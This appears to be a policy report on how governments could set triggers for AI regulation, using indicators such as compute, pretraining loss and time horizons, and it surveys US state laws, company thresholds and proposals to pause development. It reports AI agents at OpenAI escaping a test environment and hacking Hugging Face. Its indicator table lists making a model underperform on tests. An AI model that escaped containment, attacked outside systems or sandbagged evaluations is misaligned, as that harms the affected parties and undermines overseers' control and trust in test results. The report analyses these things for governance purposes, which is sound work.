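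*Technology Foresight and Technology Assessment for Sustainable Development* (Plekhanov and Lim, 2025), a United Nations study, recommends that developing countries build the ability to judge new technologies before buying or regulating them. It describes two ways to do this. Technology assessment examines the likely effects of a specific technology, usually for an upcoming decision. Technology foresight brings many groups together to explore longer-term possibilities. Singapore runs this work from the centre of government, Austria through a decentralised network and Chile through its parliament, so a country can choose a form that suits its institutions.

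Both methods take time, and Plekhanov and Lim report that many countries lack staff trained to use them. A full national exercise on AI could be out of date before it is published. A small permanent team that updates a short assessment every few months would suit the subject better, and it could take most of its evidence from the testing institutes of larger countries.

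## Monitoring progress and tying rules to it

A team that updates an assessment every few months can keep ministers informed, but ministers may still do nothing. A trigger commits them to act, or at least to decide, when a specified event occurs. It needs an observable indicator, someone entitled to measure it, a threshold, and a response prepared in advance.

For example, a law might let inspectors into a company within 30 days if one of its models completes 80% of a fixed set of 40-hour tasks in a public institute's test. If the institute could test only released models, it might learn the result months after the company had started using the model in its own research. If it had no inspectors on its staff, the 30 days would pass before it could hire any.

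The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar gap in a proposed federal framework. Developers would have to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release, but the centre could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the centre's staffing. Vague thresholds also cause problems. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents, but four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

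### Which indicators warn early and which are hard to fake

| Indicator | When it can warn | How a company could hide or game it |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training starts | Reach the same ability with less computation |
| Pretraining loss | During training | Worsen the score on purpose, or improve the model at a later stage |
| Time horizon | Once a model is ready to test | Make the model underperform |
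| AI's share of AI research | While automation is under way | Choose a convenient definition, or keep the data secret |
| Economic effects | Months or years after release | Hard to fake, but recessions can look similar |

Pretraining loss is the newest candidate. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it particular skills, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 models and proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on this measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in the previous years.

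Measures of what the finished models can do did not speed up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives examples of how far loss and capability can diverge. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) still thought loss was a much better guide than computing power alone, because loss also reflects gains in efficiency.

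A company could also make its loss look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss would be infinite. Auditors would spot this trick, but they would need access to the training data and code to spot subtler ones.

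Tests of finished models measure ability more directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one kind, in which novices work through a simulation of part of a biological attack, some with an AI model and some without, and testers compare their success rates. But many tests are becoming too easy for the models. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, points out that companies justify releases partly by showing that a model's risk is below some limit, which is difficult once the model passes every available test.

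The share of AI research done by AI is the most direct indicator of an intelligence explosion, but outsiders can't observe it. Anthropic has started publishing its own figures, along with data on how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators about the same access as its internal risk teams, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. That would reduce secrecy, but the arrangement is voluntary and Anthropic can withdraw it.

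### Mapping early warning signs

A government cannot monitor everything, so it needs a way to choose what to watch. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes looking for milestones that make many others possible. It calls these canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air.

Their method starts by asking experts which milestones lead to the event in question. Each expert should be asked only about what they know. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and a psychologist can name human abilities that machines lack, but neither has much basis for listing the steps to human-level AI. The experts then draw a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means progress on A allows progress on B. The milestones with arrows to many others are the canaries.

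For instance, a diagram for automated AI research might have arrows from "reliably judges its own results" to long programming projects, unsupervised experiments and the design of new tests. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations they commissioned useful. If this diagram is right, the first useful AI-designed evaluation would be a better warning of automated AI research than another record on a programming benchmark.

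Cremer and Whittlestone call the method a prototype. It depends on experts drawing the arrows correctly, and AI has often acquired abilities in an order that surprised them. The method's main advantage over a survey of predicted dates is that people who disagree have to show which steps they disagree about, so they can say in advance what would change their minds.

### RAND's two suggested triggers

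Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise any plan that assumes a late arrival if AI either autonomously completes software projects that take several weeks or substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

Both may already have happened, depending on how they are measured. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. If it keeps rising by five percentage points a month, it will reach 50% in January 2027. If it follows an S-curve through the same two points, it passed 50% around October. At Google DeepMind, people were still involved in most code changes that month.

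The software trigger is just as ambiguous. Redwood Research's estimate for easily checked programming tasks, at 50% success, would put AI well beyond several weeks, while Naam's estimate for OpenAI's own work, at 80% success, is about 12 minutes. A government that adopts either trigger therefore has to specify in advance the tasks, the success rate and how many companies must reach the threshold, or it will be arguing about whether the trigger has been met when it should be acting.

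### How much warning a trigger gives

Suppose a government wants new rules in force before AI can complete a month-long software task (167 working hours), and starts drafting them when the horizon reaches 8 hours. Going from 8 hours to 167 is a 20.9-fold increase, or 4.4 doublings. The government has about 31 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and about 18 if it doubles every four.

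The doubling time can also change after the trigger. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40% acceleration in METR's trend to October 2024. A similar acceleration just after the trigger would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months and cut the warning time from 31 months to 22.

Recent American laws took between six months and about two years, depending on where the count starts.

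| Law | Count from | Count to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Its expansion to cover advanced AI, 9 July 2025 | In force, January 2026 | Just under 6 months |
| California's whole effort, including the vetoed SB 1047 | February 2024 | In force, January 2026 | About 23 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Already before the legislature, June 2025 | In force, January 2027 | At least 18 months |
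| Illinois's SB 315 | Signature, July 2026 | First required audits, 2028 | At least 17 months |

SB 53 moved quickly because California had already done much of the work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts, whose final report became the basis for SB 53 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Less than a month after that report, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments to SB 53 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Legislators also weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, so part of the speed came from the bill's weaker requirements.

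To choose a threshold, a government can work backwards. If its response takes L months and the horizon doubles every d months, it should start when the horizon reaches

167 / 2^(L/d) hours

A government that needs 23 months, as California did, would therefore have to start when the 80% horizon reaches 17 hours at the slower pace, or 3.1 hours at the faster one. METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, so at the faster pace that government should have started then.

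AI has probably passed the 8-hour threshold too. The estimate for 1 September is 26.7 hours, which is 2.6 doublings short of 167 hours. AI would reach 167 hours in July 2027 at the faster pace and in March 2028 at the slower one. These horizons are for test tasks, and performance on ordinary work may lag far behind. Still, a legislature that wants to act on a later trigger should give a regulator the necessary powers now, so that the regulator can issue an order within weeks of the trigger being met instead of waiting for a new bill.

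### What activates the existing rules

California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) compares the three states' requirements, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the audits that only Illinois requires. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to its first deadlines, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

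| Rule | What makes it apply | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developing frontier models, with annual revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
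| Illinois's SB 315 | Being a large frontier developer | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Signing it | Internal safety team and outside auditor by 31 December 2026 |

None of these rules becomes stricter when AI reaches a particular level of ability. They apply to a company because of its size, the scale of its training or its decision to sign up, and the reporting duties begin only after an incident. The laws let companies decide which abilities should trigger stricter measures, and the companies' safety frameworks name dangerous capabilities and the precautions that should follow.

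Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend this approach for California. Companies know most about their own systems, so the law lets them design their precautions, makes them publish the evidence and gives public bodies a way to check it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports starting with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But Singer and colleagues think California still has to decide how to respond if AI fully automates AI research.

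In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the hack did not meet the threshold for a report under SB 53, its AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho 2026). The law is aimed at catastrophic risk, which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* explains as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. A government would want to be warned when an AI system escapes, even if it does little harm, so the reporting threshold should be far below the harm the law is meant to prevent.

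### Why 10²⁶ operations is becoming a poor threshold

California and New York both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, so the models did not fall below the threshold because later stages of training were left out.

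Anthropic probably still falls under the laws as a company, because "most" allows for some models above the limit, and one is enough to make it a frontier developer. But duties that apply to each new frontier model, such as publishing a report when it is released, would not cover most of Anthropic's models, however capable they are.

The problem will grow as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Chan and colleagues assume, in two years a model trained with just under the limit would match one that needs 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations today. To keep the law covering models as capable as those it covers today, legislators would have to cut the limit to about 3 × 10²⁴. A limit that low would also cover many small developers, unless the law exempted them by revenue.

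A threshold based on ability avoids this but is harder to apply early. SB 1047 would have made developers certify a model's safety before training it, and ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) objected that nobody can reliably predict what an untrained model will be able to do. Legislators could use both kinds of threshold. A computing or revenue threshold would determine which companies have to give testers access, and the test results would determine which precautions those companies must take.

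### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI progress. The threshold is met if the company either observes or expects the acceleration. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, the company announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

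Acting on an expectation gives a company more time to prepare. Li and colleagues' calculations suggest that by the time anyone can be sure research is accelerating, too little time may be left. A company that waited for proof would lose much of the benefit of having a threshold.

The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot check what a company expects. Anthropic chose the threshold, made the forecast and decided that the forecast was enough. Another company with the same evidence could decide that it expected nothing unusual. METR had already concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, so the decision might have come earlier if someone else had made it. Anthropic also had mixed motives because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Rapid progress attracts investors, but they can sue a company that hides a risk.

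A public rule could require companies to publish their forecasts of AI-driven acceleration every few months and show the evidence to an independent evaluator. This could keep the early warning while removing some of the discretion. If the company and the evaluator disagreed, precautions could begin based on whichever forecast predicted earlier acceleration.

### Proposals to slow development

Some people think the warnings so far already justify slowing down. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four ways the United States could do this on its own:

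- a temporary pause, which regulators could enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research
- a maximum level of risk, estimated for each company by independent assessors

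The second option relies on publication because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay for all the work and have to give the results to its competitors. The nine-month rule has the most effect when progress is fastest. If time horizons double every four months, researchers would have to use AI with a time horizon about a fifth as long as that of the latest models, compared with two-fifths if they double every seven months. People who doubt that an explosion is coming could therefore accept the rule without expecting to give up much.

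Lifland and colleagues admit several weaknesses. Companies could generate training data before a pause and use it afterwards. Fixed shares of computing power would add most of the extra time early in an intelligence explosion, when it is least valuable. A limit on risk would avoid that problem, but it depends on subjective estimates, and a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. Their illustrative limit is also high: about a 1% chance per company per month that AI permanently takes control from people. Three companies at that level would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. They chose this limit because they think developing AI at full speed would be worse, with a 75% risk.

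Pachocki proposes holding pretraining loss at an agreed level until researchers can understand and monitor AI well enough. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal, but warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms they could not use. If the limit then ended, or one company broke it, capabilities could jump. Kaplan agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. According to Radar Digital, one is that companies might rely more on reinforcement learning, which could make models less safe. Anthropic would instead combine tests of finished models, including tests of whether they can evade monitoring, with measures of how much AI research is done by AI.

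### Proposals for a ban or an international regime

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Banning precursors makes sense if superintelligence might follow them too quickly for anyone to react. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) objects that the bill would cover systems people already use. In November, Casar made a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover AI that builds better AI, but legislators would still have to draw a line somewhere between an AI that writes code for a research team and one that runs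 the research.

A ban in one country might let another take the lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese developers learn from American models and could steal American algorithms. That effect would reduce the loss of America's lead, but it would not stop Chinese companies from making their own discoveries.

International rules would deal with the objection more directly. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). A more detailed proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would create an agency to certify each country's rules, modelled on the one that inspects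 nuclear facilities. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips.

Politics and timing both make such a regime harder to achieve. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that international meetings have turned from safety towards investment, adoption and national control of AI. Even if countries met Guterres's deadline of November 2027, they would finish in the same year that the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. Kaplan's figures also point to a technical problem with monitoring. As backslashN describes the AI Futures Project's international plan, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), developers could publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If leading models need less computing power than expected, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner.

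Other critics doubt that governments should slow AI at all yet. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but question the call for pacing and recommend measures that would be worthwhile anyway. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would avoid heavy regulation for now while building the government's capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. That could happen too late, so their approach depends on having in place early the powers and inspectors that a good trigger requires.

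Governments would need many of the same people for a pause. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could order one today with almost no preparation, but that preparing first would make it cheaper and more effective. Auditors who already knew how a company used its computers could check that it had stopped training new models while it kept serving hospitals and businesses. A government that has not decided whether to slow AI can therefore start training those auditors now.
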